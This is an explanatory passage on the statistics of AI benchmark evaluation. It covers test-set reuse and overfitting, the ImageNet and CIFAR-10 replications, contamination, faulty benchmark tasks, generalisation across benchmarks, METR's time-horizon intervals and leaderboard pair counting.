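A population interval accounts only for chance in which questions ended up in the benchmark. The formulas assume that the questions are a random draw from the population and that nobody has fitted the model to them. If either assumption fails, accuracy on new questions can fall far outside the interval, however many questions the benchmark has.

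Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested these assumptions by building new versions of two well-known image benchmarks. They split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts. Let s be the score on the old test and μ the accuracy on the population behind it, and let s′ and μ′ be the same quantities for the new test. Then:

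s − s′ = (s − μ) + (μ − μ′) + (μ′ − s′)

Recht and colleagues call s − μ the adaptivity gap. It grows when developers tune their models on the test, because the score then overstates accuracy on the population. If nobody tuned the model on the test, the gap is ordinary sampling error. The distribution gap, μ − μ′, arises when the new questions come from a harder or easier population than the old ones. Adding questions doesn't shrink this gap. The last part, μ′ − s′, is the sampling error of the new test. Tuning doesn't affect it because no developer has seen the new test.

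An interval for the difference between the two scores covers only the sampling error of both tests. If the drop is larger than that, tuning or a change of population must explain the rest, but we can't tell which from a single model's drop.

### Picking the best of fifty

A score can be too high even if no developer looked at the test. Suppose 50 models all have a population accuracy of 80% and take the same test of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 84%, 4 points too high.

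The usual interval for that model, 84% ± 3.2 points, does not contain its population accuracy of 80%. Even Wilson's interval contains 80% only if none of the 50 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors above 80%. The probability of that is 0.975⁵⁰, so the winner's nominal 95% interval contains its population accuracy only about 28% of the time.

The bias is smaller when the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their marks have a correlation of 0.8, most of the sampling error moves all 50 scores up or down together and doesn't affect which model wins. The part that differs between models has a standard deviation √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, times that of the total sampling error. The winner's score is then about 1.8 points too high, and its interval covers the model's true accuracy about 85% of the time. The bias also shrinks if some models are better than others, because more of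 the winner's lead then comes from skill.

If the models always give the same answers, 84% is exactly the winner's accuracy on the fixed dataset, and it is wrong only as an estimate for the population. If the answers vary between runs, rerunning the same questions would remove the part of the lead that came from lucky runs. The part that came from questions that happen to suit the winner would remain, as it did for Jordan's luckiest training seeds.

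Evaluators can avoid the bias by choosing the winner on 250 of the questions and reporting its score on the other 250, which widens the interval to about ± 5.0 points. Alternatively, they can use intervals wide enough to cover all 50 accuracies at once, which are about ± 5.9 points by Šidák's method. The Šidák intervals are valid only if the developers finished all 50 models before anyone saw a score.

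### Learning from the scores

Developers usually look at a score, change the model and test it again, so each new model depends on the test questions through the earlier scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the theoretical limits. If developers fix k models in advance, the largest error grows roughly like √(log k/N). If later models depend on earlier scores, it can grow like √(k/N). Going from 100 models to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.4 and the second by 10.

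Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 500 true-or-false questions. They submit 100 answer sheets filled in at random and learn the score of each. The best sheet will get about 56%, but they can score higher by combining the sheets. First, they reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which brings those sheets above 50% and raises the average of all 100 to about 51.8%. Then they take the majority answer on each question, which gives a score of about 64%. On new questions, the same method of guessing would get about 50%.

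Honest analysis can produce the same error. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which are set aside for testing. Every example has 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier can be more than 50% accurate on new examples. The analyst picks the attributes that correlate most strongly with the label in the training data, keeps those whose correlation has the same sign in the holdout data, and combines them into a classifier. With 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. The ordinary 95% interval for 10,000 examples extends less than one percentage point either side of the score, so the error was about 14 times the interval's half-width.

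The mistake was to use the holdout set both for choosing attributes and for the final test. Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout data:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout data.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program returns the training average.
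4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

The analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout set when the two averages agree, and the noise hides the influence of any single example when they disagree. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any person's data. The number of valid answers can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of disagreements stays below a limit that grows with the square of that size. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but its answers could be off by as much as the threshold, which was 4 points. The analyst could still find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label.

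Competitions need a simpler method, because participants submit only their answers and the organisers publish a ranking. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose publishing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the participant sees the old best score. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant's published score can rise at most about 100 times, even after a million submissions, so participants learn little about the hidden answers. They prove that, after k submissions on N questions, the error in the best score grows at most like (log k/N)^(1/3), apart from slowly growing factors, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √k. But the Ladder gives no accurate score for submissions that don't improve on the best.

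The Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard on real submissions from a competition with little overfitting. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

These worst cases require developers to use the scores in an especially damaging way. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examines what usually happens, using 120 classification competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle splits each test set into two parts, normally at random. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition and on the private part only at the end. Because both parts come from the same population, there is no distribution gap,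 and a public score that is consistently higher than the private one indicates overfitting.

In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score, the average difference between public and private scores was between −2 and +2 points, and the differences were spread evenly around zero. Five competitions had larger differences. One had a split that wasn't random, and the other four had test sets that were very small or effectively small. One of those four had about 4,000 examples, but they came from only seven people, so they formed seven clusters.

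Roelofs and colleagues found slightly more overfitting among the best submissions. In a competition with 24,532 submissions to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth scored roughly a point higher on the public part than on the private part. The two parts had 59,657 and 139,199 examples, so sampling error would explain a difference of only about half a point. The overfitting was therefore probably real but small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples for reasonable protection against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of the site's first 15 years, likewise found that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

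Mania and colleagues offer an explanation based on how similar models are. They compared 66 models on ImageNet and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. Independent errors would have given 62%, so the correlation between two models' marks is about 0.6. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

With 50,000 test images, the standard error of a typical ImageNet score is 0.19 points. If the 66 models were equally good and had this correlation, the best score would be less than 0.3 points too high. Even without allowing for similarity, a standard bound shows that the scores of about 257,000 such models would probably all be within a point of the truth, as long as developers fix the models in advance. Allowing for similarity roughly quadruples that number. Tuning still adds risk, because the bound must then cover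 every model that developers might have built in response to the scores. Similarity reduces this risk too. An automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10, the smaller image benchmark that Jordan used, produced models that agreed on about 97.5% of the images.

This evidence is about the repeated use of scores. Kaggle participants could not see the hidden answers, but many language models have trained on text that contains a benchmark's questions and solutions.

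### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, remade

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes the group's first experiment, for which they collected about 2,000 new test images. The images came from the same source as CIFAR-10, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by keyword, where most of the pictures for the relevant keywords were still unused. The researchers matched CIFAR-10's mix of keywords, so that "airplane", for example, again included many stealth bombers. One researcher selected images using the original instructions for annotators, and another checked the selection. They removed near-duplicates of existing images and ran no classifiers until the set was complete.

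For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, as the original team had done, and paid crowd workers to check them. The final set had 10,000 new images. The table shows some results from their 2019 paper. The last column gives the half-width of a 95% interval for the drop, calculated from their separate intervals for the two scores.

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop (points) | Sampling error of the drop |
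|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | ± 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | ± 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | ± 1.7 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | ± 1.0 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | ± 1.0 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | ± 1.1 |

The drops are three to five times the half-width on CIFAR-10 and about eleven times on ImageNet, so sampling error can't explain them. The best ImageNet model had an original 95% interval of 82.5% to 83.2% but an accuracy of 72.2% on the new images.

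The ranking hardly changed, however. Among the ImageNet models, ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both tests, AlexNet ranked 64th on both, and the best model on the old test ranked third on the new one. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.69 additional points on the new one for CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 points for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19).

Recht and colleagues take this as evidence against overfitting through reuse. Newer models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exclude overfitting that raises every model's score by about the same amount.

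Their own explanation for the pattern is a difference in difficulty. As in the mixed models described earlier, every model has a skill, a, and every image has a difficulty, which follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and a model classifies an image of difficulty d correctly with probability Φ(a − d), its accuracy on the whole test is:

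accuracy = Φ((a − m)/√(v + 1))

A harder test has a larger m, which lowers every model's accuracy but leaves their order unchanged. To check this against the table, we can convert each accuracy to its position on the bell curve, where 50% is 0, 84% is 1 and 97.7% is 2. On CIFAR-10, the best model and VGG both moved down by 0.45, although the best model lost 2.9 percentage points and VGG lost 8.1. Near 100%, the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points. On ImageNet, the best model moved down by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31. On this scale, better models don't drop less than others, but there is still no sign that years of tuning made the newest models drop much more.

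Like the simple mixed model, the equation assumes that an image hard for one model is hard for all. Rankings can change if models rely on different clues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model would do well on new X-rays from the same collection but could fail on undiagnosed patients. The article also reports that Salaudeen and Koyejo found that many common tests of performance on new kinds of data contain no such misleading clues. On those tests, models with higher scores on the old data also do better on the new data, but this may not hold where misleading clues exist.

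### Were the new images harder?

If the images were harder, the next question is how that happened despite so much care. For every ImageNet photograph, crowd workers had seen a grid of images and selected those that showed a given object. The selection frequency is the share of workers who selected the image. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, using different rules for this frequency:

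| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images averaged 71% in the same experiment. Recht and colleagues had checked the label of every image in all three sets by hand, yet accuracy varied by 14 points between the sets. Accuracy varied by about as much among all the neural networks they tested that were better than AlexNet.

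Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the images in the first set, which was expected to be a fair match, were less clear than their measured frequencies suggested. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from only about ten workers, so some unclear images received high estimates by chance.

Suppose each worker selects a clear image with a probability of 90% and an unclear one with a probability of 60%. An image with eight votes from ten workers could be either kind. If 90% of the images in ImageNet are clear, about 94% of its images with eight votes will be clear. If only 40% of the images in the Flickr pool are clear, about 52% of its images with eight votes will be. Choosing Flickr images to match ImageNet's vote counts therefore replaces many clear images with unclear ones, even though the average number of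 votes stays the same.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at each image again. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear. After correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise in the frequencies, they estimated that 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop came from the choice of images, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points. As a check on this explanation, they matched the images in Recht and colleagues' original data using five workers instead of ten, which makes the frequencies noisier, and the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

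The dispute is mainly about how much accuracy really changes under a fair replication. In both accounts, most of the measured drop comes from the distribution gap. The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the images or from overfitting, and Engstrom and colleagues can't separate the two because nobody can measure accuracy on the original population directly. Either way, a small sampling problem in the vote counts moved accuracy by eight times the half-width of the new test's interval, which makes it hard to use such an interval to predict a score on the next ImageNet.

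### Questions the model has already seen

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers often appear. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and has an accuracy of a on the rest. Its expected score is:

c + (1 − c) × a

If c is 20% and a is 60%, the score will be about 68%. On 500 questions, the population interval is ± 4.1 points, which excludes the 60% the model would score on unseen questions. With 10,000 questions from the same contaminated source, the interval would narrow to ± 0.9 points but still be centred on 68%. The fixed-dataset interval remains correct because the model does answer the contaminated questions correctly.

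The original fixes for the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified are available in public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised some of the original fixes. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because contaminated benchmarks can make rival models look better. Memorisation by three companies' models, including OpenAI's own, is still good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points the models gained.

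To estimate the gain, researchers can write new questions that resemble the old ones. An early example was GSM1k (2024), a set of over a thousand new school mathematics problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8K. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

Such comparisons need large tests. For a model that scores about 80%, the difference in accuracy between 500 old questions and 500 new ones has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the true drop is at least 7 points. Even with unlimited new questions, the drop would have to be at least 5 points for the same chance of detection, because the old score would still have sampling error. Pairing can't help, since the two tests have no questions in common. A drop that isn't significant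 is therefore weak evidence that a small benchmark is free of contamination.

Testing several models can help explain a drop in accuracy. If the new questions are simply harder, models of similar strength should lose similar amounts of accuracy, as they did on the remade image tests. A model that loses much more than the others was probably trained on some of the old questions. This check fails if all the models were trained on them, which is quite possible for a popular benchmark.

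Evaluators can also use questions newer than the model's training data, as Zhou and colleagues did with the latest LeetCode problems. The model can't have memorised these questions, but they may be easier or harder than earlier ones, which would create a distribution gap. They also stop being new once someone trains a model on more recent data.

### Questions with the wrong answer

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro for a different reason. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then checked the tasks with an automatic filter, which used the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests that grade them to flag 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated the code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five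 experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. Some instructions left out necessary requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. These faults can make a score too low or too high. The engineers and the agents also disagreed about how common each fault was. The engineers judged insufficient checking by the tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

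With 731 tasks, the population interval around 80.3% is ± 2.9 points. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. The model passed 587 tasks in total, so based on the results alone, its pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%. That range is about five times as wide as the interval. In that case, the model also passed at least 75 broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were weak, or because it guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original solution.

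Faulty marking doesn't fit neatly into the three-part gap because the old and new scores could agree perfectly if both benchmarks came from the same process and had the same share of broken tasks. The interval would then cover its target, the average mark in that population, but this average would differ from the share of problems the model can solve. Adding questions would make the estimate of the average mark more precise without correcting that difference.

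### Keeping the questions secret

Withholding a test is the most direct way to guard against contamination and memorised answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI is building its own non-public tests. But outsiders can't check a developer's private test for faulty questions, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows how much such checks can find.

A neutral organisation can hold the questions instead. In July 2026, NIST (2026) published the road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos as the first subjects, and NIST eventually plans to have hundreds of tasks. It intends to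 publish a measure of uncertainty with every score.

Because developers never receive the data, they can't train on them, even by accident. But they will still see scores, so a developer who submits many versions of a model could gradually tune it to the hidden test. Limiting the number of submissions or publishing scores through a method like the Ladder would reduce that risk. Keeping the data secret also doesn't reduce the distribution gap. NIST warns that results on AITE's few datasets may not resemble results on new data and tasks. It expects that some generalisation may become possible, in some circumstances, once the programme has many more datasets.

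## Do results on several benchmarks carry over to other tasks?

Researchers often test a new method on five or ten benchmarks and conclude that it improves reasoning, or programming, or language models in general. Such a claim is about a population of task types, so each benchmark is a single observation. Adding questions to a benchmark makes that observation more precise, but increasing the number of observations requires more benchmarks.

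### Twenty nouns and the whole language

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for decades. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised psychologists for treating the words in an experiment as fixed in their analysis, then drawing conclusions about the whole language. Suppose 30 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs and recognise the nouns faster. The usual analysis averages each person's times over the words and checks whether the difference is consistent from person to person. If it is, other people would probably also recognise these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. But the nouns on the list may just happen to be easy, and testing more people wouldn't reveal that.

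R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the problem back to Coleman in 1964 and extends it to experiments with faces, voices, pictures and logic problems. It adds that ignoring the problem isn't always an error, since a study of how fast people read the ten digits, for example, has no other digits to generalise to.

Clark's remedy combines two tests. Each uses an F statistic, which is the squared difference between the two groups divided by an estimate of its variance. F1 takes the variance from differences between people, and F2 takes it from differences between words. Clark's combined statistic is:

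min F′ = F1 × F2/(F1 + F2), or equivalently 1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2

Each 1/F is a variance divided by the same squared difference, so the formula adds the variance from people to the variance from words. With F1 = 9 and F2 = 3, min F′ is 2.25, well below the threshold of about 4 for significance at the 5% level.

Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which would turn a 5% false positive rate into at least 50%. But min F′ was very conservative when the words differed little from each other, or when the effect differed little from person to person.

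Many psychologists settled for reporting F1 and F2 separately and requiring both to be significant. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, rejected this rule. If F1 and F2 are both 5, each is significant, but min F′ is only 2.5, which is not significant. They also argued that F1 is enough when experimenters have carefully matched the words in the two groups or used every word in every condition, because then the difference can't come from one group having easier words.

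Comparisons of AI models already control for question difficulty, since both models answer the same questions, but the gap between them still varies from question to question (ω²). Similarly, testing two methods on the same five benchmarks prevents either from getting an easier set, but it doesn't show how much the gain would vary on other tasks.

### Five gains

Suppose a new training method gains 4, 3, 1, −1 and 3 points on five benchmarks, for a mean of 2 points. The benchmarks are large, and the researchers have trained enough models that each gain has a standard error of only 0.3 points. The mean gain on these five benchmarks then has a standard error of 0.3/√5, or 0.13 points, so the 95% interval is 2 ± 0.3 points.

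For other tasks, the spread between benchmarks matters. The squared distances of the five gains from their mean add up to 16, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the mean is 2/√5, or 0.89. With only five observations, the estimate of the standard deviation is itself unreliable, so Student's t distribution replaces the usual 1.96 with 2.78:

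2.78 × 2/√5 ≈ 2.5

The interval for the mean gain over tasks of this kind is 2 ± 2.5 points, which includes zero. Using a multiplier of 1.96 would have given 2 ± 1.8 points and a significant result.

Someone with one particular new task in mind needs a wider interval still, because that task's gain will differ from the mean. Its variance is the variance of a single gain plus the variance of the estimated mean:

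2.78 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 6.1

| Target | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Mean gain on these five benchmarks | 2 ± 0.3 points |
| Mean gain over tasks like these | 2 ± 2.5 points |
| Gain on one further task | 2 ± 6.1 points |

The general formula adds one more level to the variance of a paired difference. For two finished models, K benchmarks with N questions each, and R runs per question, the variance of the mean gain is:

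σ_g²/K + ω²/(KN) + (μ_{w,A} + μ_{w,B})/(KNR)

Here σ_g² is the variance of the true gain across benchmarks. More runs shrink only the last term, and more questions shrink the last two. Only more benchmarks shrink σ_g²/K. In the example, nearly all of the measured variance of 4 is σ_g², since measurement error contributes only 0.3² = 0.09. Even infinitely large benchmarks would therefore leave the interval at about ± 2.5. Narrowing it to ± 1 would take about 18 benchmarks with the same spread in gains.

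### Benchmarks are a poor random sample

The interval of ± 2.5 points depends on the assumption that the five benchmarks resemble a random sample of the tasks the claim covers. This assumption is easier to defend for the questions within a benchmark, because the people who wrote them could write more in the same way, while there is no comparable procedure for producing new kinds of tasks.

Benchmark makers also favour tasks that a program can grade and that don't depend on months of shared history with colleagues. Researchers then choose among these benchmarks, often after using some to develop their method. If they drop a benchmark because the method didn't help on it, both the mean gain and the spread of gains will mislead readers.

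Benchmarks can also form clusters, as questions do. Suppose the benchmarks with gains of 4, 3 and 3 points all test mathematics, while the other two test programming and translation. If the claim is about subjects, there are only three observations: the mathematics average of 3.3, then 1 and −1. Their mean is 1.1 points, and the interval widens to ± 5.4. Three or five observations are too few to check whether the gains follow a bell curve, an assumption behind using the t distribution.

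There is no established figure for how much error this adds. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists how far evaluations generalise between domains as an open research question. The interval from five benchmarks is still a useful warning. If the gains vary widely among benchmarks that researchers chose for convenience, they probably vary at least as much among tasks in general.

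### Testing across datasets, or across trainings

Janez Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) treats each dataset as one observation. To compare two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between their scores on each dataset by size, ignoring sign, and then adds up the ranks of the gains and of the losses separately. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so a very uneven split between the two sums is evidence that one method is better. Using ranks keeps one dataset with a very large gain from dominating the result, and the test doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks.

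In the five-benchmark example, the 1-point loss and the 1-point gain tie for the smallest difference, so each gets a rank of 1.5, and the ranks of the losses add up to 1.5 out of a total of 15. Of the 32 equally likely patterns of gains and losses, three have a sum that small. Doubling for the opposite direction gives a p-value of 6/32, or 0.19. Even five gains out of five would give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.06, so the test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six benchmarks.

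Demšar's approach also avoids the problem of overlapping training sets. Researchers may retrain on the same dataset many times, but they use the results only to get a more reliable score for that dataset, and the test measures variation between datasets. If the datasets are independent, the test assesses a method's typical advantage on datasets like those tested.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers often compare methods on a fixed set of video games. Training is expensive, so they may train each method only a few times per game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, shows how to compute an interval from so few training runs. Their bootstrap keeps every game, resamples the runs within each game with repeats allowed, and recomputes the overall score. It does this many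 times. Three runs are too few to estimate the score on any one game well, but across 26 games they provide 78 results for estimating the overall score.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as that overall score. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a few games with extreme scores influence it less than they would an ordinary mean. It is also less variable than the median.

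These intervals describe the method's performance on these particular games. Their width shrinks toward zero as training runs are added, however much the method's advantage varies from game to game. They are appropriate for checking whether one method beats another on a standard set of games or just had lucky seeds, but they are too narrow for a claim about reinforcement learning in general. Rliable, the program that Agarwal and colleagues released with the paper, also has an option to resample the games.

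The two approaches can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same results without either being wrong. In the five-benchmark example, resampling the trainings would show a clear average gain, but Demšar's test would not show a significant one.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it.

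In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the equation for the success probability p on a task that takes a human time t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model resembles the mixed models described earlier, but uses human time instead of an estimated difficulty.

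Version 1.1 of the task collection has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. To get an interval, METR resamples at three levels:

1. Draw families at random, with repeats allowed.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks.
3. For each task drawn, draw from the model's attempts, of which there are typically eight.
4. Fit the equation again and record h.

Repeating these steps many times gives the 95% interval. Families come first because they are clusters, like questions about the same passage.

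*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats the AI models as fixed and the tasks as draws from a distribution. It formally defines the horizon as the task length at which a model's average success over that distribution is 50%. METR's interval is therefore meant for claims about one finished model on new families of tasks similar to those in the collection.

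METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its estimates. This choice often makes the confidence interval extend a factor of two in both directions. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would reduce the uncertainty only on the mixed third.

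The interval can be even wider. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A few tasks can change an estimate a lot. Removing the 34 public tasks lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had scored high on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

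METR resamples separately for each model, so readers can't compare the published intervals directly to decide whether one model has a longer horizon than another. For a paired comparison, an evaluator would draw the same task families for both models in each resample and compute the difference between their horizons.

METR also treats the human times as exact when computing its intervals, although some are averages of a few attempts and others are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. The doubling time of the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

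### From software to other work

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it introduced version 1.1. METR (2026) reports that the new values generally lay within the earlier intervals. This is some evidence that the intervals are wide enough for similar tasks, but it is limited because both versions draw on the same three collections of software and research tasks.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11, but METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The bootstrap can't include this variation because it only draws tasks from the collection. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether the trend held in other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons.

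METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score, so METR doesn't take an eight-hour horizon to mean that an agent can do a professional's eight hours of work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR could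 not have predicted either result by resampling its earlier software tasks and had to add tasks of a different kind.

### When the models are a sample too

Some claims are about models in general, such as "the top coding agents are now nearly equal". Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, distinguishes four cases, since the models and the tasks can each be treated as fixed or sampled. The paper's example is a leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified with 134 entries, each a combination of a model and agent software, that all attempted the same 500 software tasks. Huang calls two entries nearly tied if their scores differ by at most 5 points, which is true of 15.9% of all pairs.

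The width of the 95% interval around 15.9% depends on what could have been different:

| Entries | Tasks | The claim is about | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | These entries on these tasks | 0 points |
| Fixed | Sampled | These entries on similar tasks | 2.4 points |
| Sampled | Fixed | Similar entries on these tasks | 4.3 points |
| Sampled | Sampled | Similar entries on similar tasks | 4.8 points |

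For sampled tasks, Huang resampled the 12 code repositories instead of individual tasks. The zero in the top row is correct only if the recorded answers are also fixed. If another run could change them, the claim in that row needs an interval too.

The 134 entries form 134 × 133/2 = 8,911 pairs, which are not independent because many pairs share an entry. Treating them as independent gives an interval only 1.5 points wide, which is too narrow for a claim about future entries. Four methods that allow for shared entries gave intervals between 2.35 and 2.86 times as wide.

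The pairs aren't independent because each entry appears in 133 of them. An entry with a middling score is close to many others, while one with an extreme score is close to few. Let ζ be the variance, from entry to entry, of the chance of a near tie with a randomly chosen opponent. Every pair has two members, so each of the M entries contributes to the average with a weight of 2/M. For large M, the variance is therefore approximately:

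M × (2/M)² × ζ = 4ζ/M

Precision depends on the number of leaderboard entries, M, rather than the number of pairs they form. If an analyst treats the pairs as independent, the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but the actual error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√M, so the mistake gets worse as the leaderboard grows. In Huang's exact calculation for an artificial population with a known answer, the nominal 95% interval contained the true share 31% of the time with 40 entries and only 16% of the time with 160. Methods that allowed for shared entries had 93% to 94% coverage.

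Huang presents the SWE-bench intervals as a sensitivity check, not as a forecast about future entries, because developers choose what to submit and the 134 entries aren't a random sample. Many entries may also use the same underlying model. In that case the independent unit could be the model family, and the correct interval would be even wider if entries from the same family resemble each other. The leaderboard's records are too incomplete to check this, since the model is missing for 43 of the 134 entries.

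Repeated models can also change a figure that describes a leaderboard exactly and so needs no confidence interval. On a Terminal-Bench leaderboard with 43 entries but only 22 model names, 16.7% of all pairs of entries were nearly tied. When Huang excluded pairs with the same model name and gave every pair of different names equal weight, the share fell to 11.9%. An average over benchmarks also depends on how they are weighted. If three of five benchmarks test mathematics, mathematics gets three-fifths of the weight unless the evaluator first averages those three into one score.
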